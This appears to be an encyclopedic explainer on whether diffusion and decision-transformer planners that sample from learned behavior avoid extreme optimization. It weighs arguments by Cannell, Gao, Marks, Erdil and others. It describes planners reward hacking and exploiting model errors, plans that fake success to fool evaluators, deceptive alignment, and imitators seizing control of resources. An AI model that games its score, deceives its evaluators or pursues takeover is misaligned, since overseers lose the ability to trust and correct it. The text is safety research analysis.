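# Does planning by sampling from learned behavior models limit extreme optimization?

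## What it means to plan by sampling from a learned model of behavior

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions before taking the first one. A robot arm that stacks blocks has to plan its movements, and a driverless car has to plan for the next few seconds of road. Engineers usually train a model to predict how the world responds to actions, then use a search program to look for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In the early 2020s, researchers began building another kind of planner. They train a generative model, like those that produce images or text, on records of past behavior. They then sample plans from it, favoring those that score well.

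An automated planner that searches hard for a high score can find plans that score well for reasons nobody intended, and some of those plans do harm. A planner that produces only the kinds of actions people already take may avoid this old problem, or the remaining pressure toward high scores may bring it back.

### Searching a learned model of the world

A plan, or trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions, written τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A state describes the situation, such as the positions of a robot arm and the blocks it moves, and an action is whatever the planner controls. In ordinary model-based planning, engineers use recorded data to fit a dynamics model f, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, so sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). A reward function assigns a number to every step, and the plan's return, R(τ), is the sum of these numbers. The planner searches for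 the actions with the highest predicted return.

The cross-entropy method is a common way to search. The program draws many random action sequences, runs each one through the model, keeps those with the best predictions and draws the next batch near them. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, applied this method to released world models (learned models that predict the future from camera images), drawing 300 sequences per round and using the best 30 to generate the next round. They also executed the current plan in a simulator after every round. On a task that requires an agent to go through a door between two rooms, the plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's estimate of the plan kept improving over the first 30 rounds.

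A sequence can get a good prediction because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and the search keeps both kinds. If the model rarely errs, the best of a handful of sequences will probably be a good plan. The best of thousands, refined repeatedly toward better predictions, is more likely to be one that the model overestimates. Roboticists call this model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) says the optimization finds states where the model is "erroneously optimistic". In *World Models* (2018), an agent that practiced inside a learned copy of a video game found a way to extinguish fireballs after their launch, but the trick failed in the actual game.

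*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) compares such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized against a classifier until it is confidently wrong. Tian and colleagues show one, a mosaic of colored blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Bad plans of this type can be hard to detect. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data, so the problem was mostly unusual combinations of ordinary actions. For 95% of the failing plans on that task, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real camera frame. The damage varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it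 failed on 8% or less.

### When the score itself is wrong

An error in the goal can mislead a planner in much the same way as an error in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares the two by how they affect the ranking of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A learned model is exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real world. A pair of reward functions is hackable if, in the same world, one policy ranks above another under the first function but below it under the second. A short construction turns any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, but the reverse does not always work.

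The reward in a planner is nearly always a proxy reward, a measurable score that differs from what people really want. For example, a call center wants its customers' problems solved but scores its staff by calls closed per hour. This is a fair measure over the ordinary range of working habits, because people who know the products close calls faster. But the highest score goes to someone who answers each call and immediately hangs up. Extreme optimization of a proxy reward is a search strong enough to find options like this, which raise the score but no longer serve the real aim. The result is reward hacking in the everyday sense, a gain in proxy reward that does nothing for the real aim or harms it.

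A perfect model of the world would not protect against this, since it would correctly predict that hanging up closes the call. Limiting the options might help. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* recommends a similar limit for faulty dynamics models, which is to learn the distribution of the data behind the model and constrain the optimization to it. At the call center, the planner would consider only the ways of handling a call that appear in the recordings. Planners that sample from learned behavior build a softer version of this limit into how they generate plans.

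### Diffuser: removing noise from a whole plan

Janner and colleagues named their planner Diffuser, after the diffusion models that generate images. To train a diffusion model for planning, engineers repeatedly add a little random noise to a recorded plan until only noise remains. A neural network receives the plan at various stages and learns to estimate the noise, with the squared error of its estimate as the training loss. To generate a plan, the program starts from pure noise and removes some at each of N steps. At step i, the network computes a mean μ from the current noisy plan τⁱ, and the program draws the slightly cleaner plan τⁱ⁻¹ from a normal distribution with mean μ and a preset covariance Σ. Because the starting noise and the later draws are random, repeated runs give different plans, roughly as varied as the recordings.

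Diffuser represents a plan as a table with one column per moment, each containing a state and an action, and removes noise from all the columns together. An ordinary dynamics model predicts forward one moment at a time, but Janner and colleagues wanted where a plan has to end to influence the decisions made earlier. Within a single denoising step, each column depends only on its neighbors, and the plan as a whole becomes consistent over many steps. This allows the model to join pieces of different recordings. After training only on straight paths, it could produce V-shaped ones, so even without any reward, sampling can combine familiar parts into a new plan.

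Reward comes in through a second factor. Let p(τ) be the probability that the trained model gives to a plan, and let h(τ) be a function that is large for plans with some desired property. The planner aims to sample from

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". A plan that p rules out completely stays at zero however large h is. A plan that p makes merely improbable can become common if h favors it strongly enough. For reward, Janner and colleagues take h(τ) to be exp(R(τ)), which makes the target a case of reward tilting: a reweighting of p in proportion to exp(βR), here with the reward strength β equal to 1.

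Exact sampling from this target is intractable, so Diffuser approximates it by nudging every denoising step. The full loop runs as follows.

1. Observe the current state of the world and fill the table with noise.
2. Compute the mean μ of the next, cleaner plan, and move it to μ + αΣ∇J(μ).
3. Draw the cleaner plan from a normal distribution around the moved mean, and overwrite its first state with the true current state.
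4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone, then execute the first action only, observe what happened and start over.

J is a separate network, trained on the same recordings, that predicts the return of a partly noisy plan. Its gradient ∇J is the direction in which small changes to the plan raise the predicted return fastest. The covariance Σ makes the nudge larger where the denoising step is more uncertain. The engineer chooses the scale α. When α is zero, the planner only imitates. When α is one, the nudge matches the approximation to p(τ)h(τ), and that approximation is good when the reward signal varies smoothly from plan to plan. Replanning after each action limits how long the planner relies on any one sample.

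Some tasks specify a goal but no graded reward. For these, Diffuser uses inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture. Diffuser fixes the first state at the start and the last state at the goal, and restores both after every denoising step, while the model fills in a plausible path between them. In their maze experiments, Janner and colleagues executed such a path from beginning to end without replanning.

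The behavior model contains no information about reward, so one trained model can serve many tasks with different choices of h. The model's advantage also seems to depend on using it as a sampler. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as a plain dynamics model in a conventional search method, it performed no better than random.

### The decision transformer: requesting a return

A transformer is the type of neural network behind large language models, which predict the next word from the words before it. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to behavior. It represents each recorded plan as a sequence with three entries per moment: the return-to-go (the sum of all rewards from that moment to the end), the state and the action. The network learns to predict each action from the recent entries up to and including the current state. Training consists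 entirely of imitating recordings, both good and bad, with each action labeled by how well things went afterwards.

To use the network, an operator picks a target return, such as the return an expert would achieve. The network takes the target and the current state as input and outputs an action. The program executes the action and subtracts the reward from the target. If the target was 10 and the first action earned 3, the next target is 7. The program repeats these steps until the episode ends.

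A toy problem in the paper shows why such a request can produce better behavior than most of the data contain. An agent moves around a small network of nodes and loses one point per move until it reaches a goal node. The training data are random walks, with no skilled examples. But from any node, some walks happened to take the right exit, and the labels link that exit to a high return. Given a request for the highest possible return at every node, the transformer chooses these exits, which together form a shortest path.

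No part of this procedure searches for an input that maximizes a learned function. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is why the decision transformer worked without the conservative penalties common in other algorithms that learn from fixed datasets, since optimizing a learned value function tends to exploit its inaccuracies. "Sampling" is a slightly loose word for the procedure. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, they trained the network with squared error, and it outputs one predicted action with no random draw.

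### The base distribution and how to measure distance from it

Both systems contain a behavior model, which is a generative model trained to produce plans like those in a dataset of recorded behavior. Its base distribution is the set of probabilities p(τ) it assigns to plans before any steering. Diffuser represents this distribution over whole plans. A decision transformer generates only the actions and the environment supplies the states, so p(τ) comes from the two together, with requested returns as common as they were in the data. The trusted behavior is the real policy that produced the data, usually that of people. The behavior model approximates this policy from a finite number of examples.

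The standard measure of how far steering has moved a planner is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If q is the distribution after steering and p the one before, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) ln( q(τ) / p(τ) ),

with the sum running over all plans. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. The value is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose that call-center staff complete 99% of calls and cut off 1%, while a steered planner completes 90% and cuts off 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01), or about −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.14 nats. A planner that cut off every call would have a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the staff had never cut off a call and the model gave that outcome a probability of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite for any steered planner that sometimes cut off calls. The order of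 p and q also matters, since exchanging them in the first example gives 0.07 nats.

Divergence adds up over a long plan even when each step looks ordinary. For example, if a random walker has three equally likely exits at each of five nodes, any particular route has probability 1/243. A planner that always takes that route diverges from the random walk by ln 243, or about 5.5 nats, even though the walker makes each of those moves a third of the time.

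Engineers also use the divergence during training. A common objective is expected reward minus a weighted divergence from a reference policy, typically the policy that collected the data. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes this objective for robots. The weight determines how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference.

### Conditioning, guidance and selection

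Steering is any method that makes a sampler favor high-reward plans. Conditioning means asking the model for plans with a stated property, as the decision transformer does with returns. The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses simpler requests. During training, its π*0.6 model (Amin and colleagues) receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether a second network estimated that an action improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold. In operation, the model is given the positive label. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that learns from episodes labeled with mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. Its operators always request quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed typical of the faster episodes.

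Guidance changes each denoising step so that samples move toward high reward or toward a stated condition. Diffuser does this with a gradient nudge. For driving, *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computes a map of costs over space and time from other road users' probable positions and progress along the route, and uses it to push the planned path during denoising. Another form, classifier-free guidance, needs no separate reward network. It compares the model's output with and without the condition and exaggerates the difference. Ai and colleagues apply it on top of their quality labels, with weights between 1.3 and 2.2 that they call moderate. Amin and colleagues warn that high weights can drive actions to the extremes of the learned range and make a robot's behavior aggressive.

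Selection chooses among the sampler's outputs without changing the sampler. In best-of-n, the simplest version, the program draws n plans and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n steers more strongly toward high-scoring plans. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system with a similar last stage. One network proposes candidate paths, another predicts how each would do on safety, comfort and efficiency, and the car follows the path with the best predicted score. The candidates are learned proposals rather than strictly random draws.

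### Where such planners run today

These methods are now being used outside the laboratory. Amin and colleagues ran π*0.6 for 13 hours straight making espresso and had it assemble boxes used for packaging in a factory. π*0.6 generates short stretches of action rather than complete plans, but it draws them from learned behavior in the same steered way. In driving, the Japanese company TIER IV trains its *diffusion planner* for Autoware, an open-source driving system, on synthetic and real driving data. The design comes from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), whose planner can be guided toward a target speed or a more comfortable ride. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that TIER IV planned to introduce diffusion-based driving gradually to mobility services at 50 locations in Japan, starting in early 2026. Much of the published evidence still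 comes from less demanding settings. According to *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026), the main diffusion planners for driving had been evaluated on replayed data or in simplified simulators, without the real-time constraints of a production system.

"Close to ordinary behavior" could mean several things for a sampling planner. The planner might be compared with trusted human behavior, the dataset or the base distribution. These can differ a good deal. For example, the reference policy of Amin and colleagues is a mixture of human behavior and earlier versions of the robot's own. Closeness might mean a small KL divergence over whole plans, or only that each action falls within the recorded range, a test that the failed cube plans of Tian and colleagues would mostly have passed. Steering can also range from a request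 for a slightly better than average result to pressure strong enough to overwhelm the learned model. A claim that a sampling planner stays near the behavior it learned from can therefore be tested only if it specifies the distribution, the measure of closeness and the amount of steering.

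## The case that sampled plans stay close to ordinary behavior

### The most face-like image

In October 2022, the AI researcher Katja Grace published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which questions the standard argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Part of that argument is that human values are fragile, so an AI system that learned nearly all of them but missed one could still produce a worthless world by optimizing hard. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose does not look normal, yet programs that learn faces from photographs usually include the nose.

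Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, was unconvinced. "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human," he wrote. He thought normal-looking samples were the wrong test because an AI system that pursues a goal would search for the highest score, and searching for the image that a face classifier scores highest tends to produce something grotesque.

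The commenter cfoster0 answered with a different extreme, the face to which a generator assigns the highest probability. "Most face-like" can mean either that face or the image that a classifier scores highest. A classifier learns to separate faces from the other pictures in its dataset, and nothing in that training keeps its score low on strange images it never encountered. A generator learns to assign probability to images like its training photographs. Since probabilities sum to one, this leaves less probability for all other images.

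A sampler draws outputs in proportion to their probability rather than searching for the most probable one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a program that simulates the coin will in practice never produce that sequence and will instead produce sequences with about 60 heads.

### Cannell's argument about diffusion planners

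In the same discussion, Jacob Cannell applied this point to planning. In his account, a diffusion planner samples from P(plan | target), the distribution of plans given that they meet some target, just as an image model samples pictures given a caption. It does not look for the plan with the highest score. His argument has four premises.

1. The planner has two separate parts. A generator learns what realistic plans look like, and an evaluator (Cannell's word was "discriminator") recognizes how well a plan meets the target.
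2. More computing power makes both parts better at their jobs. A larger generator produces more realistic plans, and a larger evaluator hits the target more reliably.
3. A plan far outside the training data is incoherent. It does not work, so it is harmless.
4. The real danger is an evaluator too weak to tell good realistic plans from bad ones.

Cannell explained the last two premises by comparing plans to pictures. A plan that makes no sense is like a picture of a grotesque face, while a disastrous plan is like a perfectly lifelike picture of a corpse when someone asked for a happy person.

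The second premise is where sampling differs most from ordinary search. In the experiments of Tian and colleagues, extra rounds of search eventually pushed plans toward the world model's errors. Using extra computation to sample more accurately only brings plans closer to the target distribution, as long as that distribution stays fixed. If an engineer uses the extra computation for best-of-n selection instead, the distribution changes and the premise no longer applies.

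The third premise is most plausible for large-scale harm. A plan to defraud a bank has many steps, and each has to work. If steering pushes the plan so far from the data that the steps no longer fit together, the fraud fails. The premise is doubtful for smaller harms, because an incoherent path for a driverless car can end in a crash, and an incoherent movement of a robot arm can injure someone nearby.

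Some harmful plans are coherent and simple, such as hanging up on a customer, and in Cannell's scheme the evaluator has to catch them. He was optimistic that evaluators could do this. Image classifiers had reached superhuman accuracy long before any program could generate realistic images, which he took as some evidence that judging plans will be easier than making them. He also thought it unfair to assume that the evaluator stays fixed while the generator improves. Engineers could retrain the two together, test planners in simulation, and spend far more time generating and judging plans than executing them.

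The comparison with images may be too favorable. Anyone can see at a glance whether a picture shows a corpse, so labels for training an image classifier are easy to collect. It may take years to find out whether a business plan will harm people, and few recordings of the worst outcomes exist to learn from.

### The evaluator's weight

Cannell conceded that an image model produces bizarre pictures if an engineer turns up the evaluator's weight, which sets how strongly the evaluator influences the sample. He wrote that diffusion planners behave the same way, with plans scoring higher but becoming less realistic as the weight increases. In Diffuser, this weight is the scale α on the gradient nudge.

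Cannell did not think that this undermined his argument, because the guidance weight is a hyperparameter, which engineers choose and training does not change. A more intelligent generator or evaluator does not raise it. He compared setting it too high to building a great AI and then deliberately crippling it. If unrealistic plans do not work, the same setting is good for both safety and performance, so engineers also have a selfish reason to choose it. Physical Intelligence uses moderate guidance weights for its robots, which gives this some support.

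That incentive depends on what the engineers measure. A robot that swings its arm too hard visibly fails at its task. But if the call center picks the weight that closes the most calls per hour, the planner's score keeps improving as it starts to hang up on people, and the engineers have good reason to turn the weight up further. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, was among those who objected that steering can bring back the optimization that Cannell's planner was supposed to avoid.

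Cannell's planner also need not stay close to human behavior. When another participant objected that a model of human actions could only propose what people would think of, he answered that the generator could learn from simulated runs of a world model instead. Its plans would be realistic, meaning they could happen, but many would be plans that no person would choose. He relies on this realism to exclude strange plans, and any protection against harmful ones has to come from the evaluator.

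### Values that the reward leaves out

Human recordings can offer further protection, as Marks (2022) argued in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. The paper begins by comparing two ways to get a picture of a cat. Optimizing an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while asking a generative model for an image that would have the caption "cat" produces a normal cat. Marks similarly wanted actions that lead to a normal-looking world that also scores well, rather than a weird one with the maximum score. He proposed agents that learn from human examples of a task and then generate new examples conditional on high reward, as a decision transformer does.

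Marks's main safety argument is that recordings of human behavior reflect preferences that engineers forgot to include in the reward. Suppose a robot has to carry boxes across a room full of vases, and the reward counts only boxes delivered. A search for the highest reward would knock over any vase on the shortest path. The people who recorded the training data walked around the vases without being told to, because they know nobody likes broken ones. A behavior model trained on these recordings therefore gives vase-breaking plans a very low probability. Marks expected such models to make other undesirable acts that earn high reward unlikely too, including reward hacking.

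Harmful plans can stay rare when a planner selects only mildly for reward. If the model breaks a vase in one plan in a million, and the planner samples only from the top 5% of plans by return, then at most one plan in 50,000 will break a vase, even if all the vase-breaking plans are in that 5%. Other methods select more strongly for reward, and Marks was more nervous about weighting plans by the exponential of their reward.

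Marks saw two more advantages. The agent learns from recordings before it acts, so it doesn't cause accidents while learning what to avoid. It is also less likely to behave in novel ways, such as deceiving people or resisting being switched off, though this also makes it less likely to find better ways of doing the task. Marks expected these agents to perform roughly as well as the best humans in the data, and not much better. To go further, he suggested retraining them on their own output, which he thought could gradually weaken the protection.

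Marks described his reasoning as somewhere between "suggestive argument sketches" and attempts to justify an intuition, and thought it deserved experiments. One experiment he proposed uses a small simulated garden in which an agent earns reward for watered tomatoes and can cheat by putting a bucket on its head. The agent would be trained on recordings that show only honest watering, and the experimenters would check whether it waters honestly too.

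He also listed reasons why the argument might fail. An unfamiliar situation might lead to unfamiliar behavior, though the image generator DALL-E 2 still produced normal-looking pictures when people typed gibberish, which he called weak evidence against this concern. A network might also reproduce human behavior by a method that is not humanlike, so that a small internal change makes it behave oddly. Bad behavior might be statistically close to good behavior, in which case a low probability of large departures gives little protection. Finally, the approach requires tasks that people can already demonstrate safely, which probably includes tending a kitchen but may not include managing a smart power grid.

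Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) later proposed, in *The Persona Selection Model*, that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the assistant's behavior, like a sampled plan, comes largely from what the model learned by imitation, though the proposal does not concern planners.

### When imitation drifts

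A commenter on Marks's post pointed out that because people stay away from the vases, the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do right next to one. If the robot accidentally drifts too close, it may behave wildly. This is a well-known weakness of imitation learning. A small error puts the imitator in a slightly unusual situation, where it makes a larger error, and after enough steps it is far from anything the demonstrator did.

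Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to underestimate the probability of each action and use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. For example, if it gives 55% to turning left and 35% to turning right, it asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. These requests quickly become rare. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability also has an upper limit when the imitator acts. For disasters, this result is very close to what a defender of sampled plans would want to prove.

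However, the theorem applies to an imitator that asks for help, and it does not cover steering toward reward. Diffuser and the decision transformer have no step for asking for help, so they produce an action in every situation, however unfamiliar.

### Pure imitation and the risk of extinction

The broadest safety claim in this debate is about systems that only imitate. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably neither take total control over humanity nor let everyone die. They reason that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A program that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts, while an advanced imitator is by definition good at imitating.

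Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary, many of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behavior. In the one closest to planning, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that an imitator might learn the rule "achieve this goal as well as possible" because it is often simpler than "achieve it as a person would", and that the best way to achieve almost any goal may involve seizing control of resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit the whole dataset, in which people's actions are mostly far from optimal and nobody takes over the world to make sure a task gets done. They argue that a rule that matches human behavior in most situations but acts optimally in a few would be cumbersome.

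Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a program able to predict people who reason about means and ends must itself be able to reason that way, and might use that ability for its own goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A calculation inside the imitator may produce the emails that would get a factory built, but the factory won't be built unless something sends them. The imitator also has to reproduce only human reasoning, which they describe as a bit lazy.

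They are more cautious about deceptive alignment, the possibility that part of a network has its own goals and imitates well during training only so that it can act freely later. They reply that such a part's only contribution to accurate predictions would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design.

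The observation about history is weaker than it seems because no one has ever had the power to control all of humanity. No recordings show what people would do with that power, and some might well use it. The claim also covers only extinction. People sometimes drive recklessly or commit fraud, so a faithful imitator of them would too.

The case depends largely on whether an imitator could acquire more power than the people it imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize beyond human ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disagrees. An AI trained on nearly all written text imitates many people at once and could draw on more knowledge than any of them has. It could also work faster, run large searches with software tools, and copy itself. Even if each action were one that some person might take, thousands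 of copies acting quickly could achieve things no person could.

Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to systems that pursue reward. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and long-term planners, which designers train to be as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible, and they want regulators to restrict the spread of such planners. A steered sampling planner combines a behavior model that imitates with a reward term that favors competence, so their argument covers it only when the steering is switched off. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty toward an imitator can fail to keep a reward-seeking agent safe.

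### Which premises are empirical

Part of the case for sampling is true by definition. A planner that samples exactly from P(plan | target) cannot produce a plan that the behavior model rules out. The rest depends on how real systems behave:

- Better behavior models have to give more realistic plans under steering, and not only when they sample freely.
- Plans far from the data have to fail harmlessly. A strange plan that works, or that fails by hitting a pedestrian, counts against this.
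- Evaluators have to recognize bad plans among realistic ones, including kinds of bad plan that were not in their training data.
- Some steering weight has to make plans useful without making them bizarre, and the tests that engineers use to choose it have to reveal the difference.
- Harmful shortcuts have to be rare in the recordings, and the trained model has to give them a similarly low probability.
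- Small errors of imitation must not grow over the length of a plan, or else the planner needs some way to notice them and get help.

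## The case that steering the sampler brings extreme optimization back

### Typical essays and good essays

Leo Gao accepted that generative models produce realistic faces, but he did not think this showed much about planning. A face generator only has to learn what typical faces look like. A planner also has to select outcomes using a score that separates good ones from bad ones. Gao thought such a score is far harder to learn, because it has to stay accurate on whatever outcomes the selection finds, including those unlike the training examples.

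His example was an essay. The most probable essay under a language model is useless because it would be a single word, or one word repeated to the end if the program corrects for length. A large supply of ordinary essays isn't much better. Someone who wants a really good essay needs a reliable way to tell which essays are good.

Cannell agreed in part. He replied that a judge who can recognize good essays may be unable to write one, so a diffusion model needs both abilities and draws from the distribution of good essays. But he also wrote that more optimization pressure gives better results according to the objective, and he asked what it would mean for pressure to "break" an objective. Gao answered that he meant reward hacking, where the score goes up, as Cannell said, but the thing people wanted gets worse. Similarly, in Tian and colleagues' search experiments, the predicted results kept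 improving for a while after the real ones had begun to get worse.

### What guidance adds

Gao's argument concerns what happens when an engineer adds guidance to a diffusion model. The evaluator then pushes each sample toward a higher score, while the base distribution restrains it. Gao compared this to training a language model to write essays that get a high learned score, with a KL penalty for departing from ordinary text. He agreed that the restraint works and that images become nightmarish without it. He did not claim that a diffusion model trained on faces and sampled without guidance is optimizing anything.

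He thinks it works by trading quality for typicality. This does little harm to a face generator, because faces are typical of the photographs it learned from, but it may greatly harm a planner if the best plan for a new problem is unlike anything in the recordings.

Diffuser approximates the target p(τ) exp(βR(τ)), which weights a plan only by its probability under the behavior model and its score. Suppose a new set of diagnostic questions would solve customers' problems twice as fast, but a call center's behavior model assigns any plan using it a probability a million times lower than that of an ordinary call. For the new plan to become as likely as the ordinary one, β times its advantage in score has to reach ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. An engineer can get there by raising β. But if hanging up is just as improbable under the model and scores at least as well, it becomes at least as likely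 as the new questions. When two plans are equally improbable, the target favors the better one only if the evaluator gives it a higher score, and the evaluator has the least data on plans this unusual.

Gao called the approach "fatally flawed" for planning, for two reasons. He thought most good futures would seem weird to people today, so a planner that favors familiar outcomes can't reach them. And because no planner has a perfect model of the world, in practice the restraint applies to plans as well as outcomes. Curing a disease has an ordinary outcome, healthy people, but the research may involve steps nobody has taken before.

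He may have underestimated how much novelty a restrained sampler allows. In a separate discussion, a commenter pointed out that image models routinely make pictures that can't have been in their training data, by combining familiar things in new ways. Diffuser similarly joined straight path segments into V shapes. A plan can therefore be new as a whole even if each part is typical. This helps if the parts of the solution already exist, but it is unclear how many hard problems are like that.

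### When more restraint improves the result

David Johnston objected that it would be "extraordinary" if every increase in regularization made performance worse. Regularization is any penalty or restriction that keeps a learned system close to something simple or familiar, and engineers use it largely because it often improves results on new cases. Gao's claim was slightly weaker than the one Johnston rejected, but the objection shows that the word "quality" is ambiguous.

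If the score is exactly right, restricting the options can only lower the best result available. If the score has errors, a restriction can lower the score and still improve the real result, because it excludes plans that the score overestimates. Tian and colleagues' search solved more problems in its early rounds than in its later ones, so stopping early would have helped. As steering toward a flawed score increases, real performance probably rises and then falls. Gao could accept all this and still doubt that the best amount of steering is good enough for tasks that require something new. Johnston's reply doesn't establish what that amount is, and it probably differs between tasks.

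### A generator trained without faces

As a test, Gao proposed training a diffusion model on all images except those containing faces, then using a classifier to guide it toward faces. He predicted that getting good faces that aren't "weird and nightmarish" would be very fiddly or impossible.

The closest published experiment appears to be in *GUIDE*, by Cywiński, Deja and colleagues (2024). They were trying to stop image classifiers from forgetting old categories while learning new ones, and did not address this dispute. They used a diffusion model trained only on pictures of goldfish and tiger sharks, and a classifier trained on all of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each sample, they used the classifier to guide the model equally strongly toward one of the two fish and toward a category absent from the model's training data.

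Every picture was still a goldfish or a shark. The guidance changed the shape, color or background. A fish guided toward "baguette" became oblong, and others appeared against hay or snow. In the full method, Cywiński and colleagues guided only toward the missing categories, but they also told the generator which known category to draw. The results were similar, and a fish guided toward "snowmobile" got a snowy background.

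This fits half of Gao's prediction, because guidance did not produce the missing object. It did not produce nightmarish images either, which looks more like Cannell's picture of a generator that keeps its output realistic. The experiment is a weak test of both views. Something always held the sample to a known category. Also, a model trained on every photograph without a face might manage to build one from other round objects, skin and hair, but a model that has learned two kinds of fish has much less to recombine.

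If planners behave the same way, a planner guided toward something truly new will return a familiar plan with a few features of the new one. That plan would often be harmless, but it wouldn't accomplish the task. It could also mislead an evaluator, just as the oblong fish has a feature that the classifier associates with baguettes but contains no bread.

Missing concepts also cause problems in ordinary use. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a pretrained image model could not draw a type of weed when given its name. The researchers fixed this by learning a new word embedding (the numbers that represent a word inside the model) from a handful of labeled photographs, and by starting from real images instead of pure noise. A small amount of new data may therefore help a lot, although someone has to find or make the examples first. Studies that remove a concept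 after training don't answer Gao's question, because the right input can often bring the concept back, as *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Perfect judges and convincing fakes

Cannell proposed fixing a weak evaluator by improving it along with the generator. Gao replied by imagining the best case, in which many perfect human labelers replace the learned evaluator. He argued that a network optimized to produce outcomes these people approve of would still go badly wrong by default. People can be fooled, and on a hard enough task, faking success may be easier than succeeding. The labelers would also have trouble judging a plan before anyone carries it out, because nobody can predict all its consequences. Gao's claim was about unrestrained optimization, and he wanted agreement on it before discussing whether staying close to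 a base distribution would help.

Cannell asked why an AI system would build Potemkin villages unless it was deceptive, and said engineers could test for deception in sandboxed simulations. He also saw no reason why imperfect planning would lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones.

Selection is a partial answer to both questions. If the evaluator scores appearances, plans that create a good appearance with little effort will score well, even if the planner has no intention to deceive. Errors in predicting consequences may be as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it, but keeping the highest-scoring plans will disproportionately keep the overrated ones. How much this matters depends on how strongly the planner selects. With mild steering, most of the plans it keeps are still ordinary.

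### Dangerous plans that people might make

Ege Erdil, a forecaster of AI progress, raised different objections in a follow-up discussion with Cannell. He agreed that diffusion models avoid the grotesque images that come from maximizing a classifier's score, but thought they do so only by staying within a learned distribution. For a planner, that is the distribution of actions people would take in a given situation. A system that samples from it could work faster and use less energy than a person, but it would repeat human mistakes and never propose a good plan that no human would have thought of.

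One way around this limit is to train an agent to pursue reward and use the human distribution to restrain it. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, work similarly. Erdil objected that some dangerous actions are quite likely under the human distribution. His example was "build an expected utility maximizer", an AI system that searches for the highest expected score. A human programmer might well try this, so a planner that did the same would stay close to human behavior by any statistical measure, but the system it built would have no such restraint.

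The example shows that the base distribution does not protect against harm that begins with a normal action. It is less clear that steering makes this action more likely, since that depends on whether the evaluator rewards it. A plan to build a maximizer would also probably fail, as most attempts to build powerful AI systems do.

Erdil was also worried about rare failures. He guessed that one or two in a million pictures from a face-generating website would look very unrealistic. This hardly matters, because a bad picture does no damage and the model's makers can correct it. A planner might make a comparably rare mistake that is catastrophic and can't be corrected. Good average behavior doesn't limit that damage, and a planner that runs millions of times will eventually produce its one-in-a-million plan even without steering.

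His last concern was that, because human behavior is so complicated, a network might learn to produce actions that look human to the people checking it instead of actions people would really take. Cannell replied that nobody had observed this in systems trained to imitate people playing the video game Minecraft.

Cannell wanted to get past the limit on ability by training the generator on simulated runs of a world model. The generator could later learn from its own simulated plans too, and so gradually produce new plans. He added that humans seem to have little difficulty planning for strange futures. He expected repeated training to bias the plans more and more toward the evaluator's goals, but thought engineers could adjust for it.

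This answers the complaint about ability but weakens the argument for safety. If the base distribution comes from the planner's own earlier plans, staying close to it no longer means staying close to what people do. Any error in the evaluator can also enter the base distribution, and staying close to that distribution will then preserve the error.

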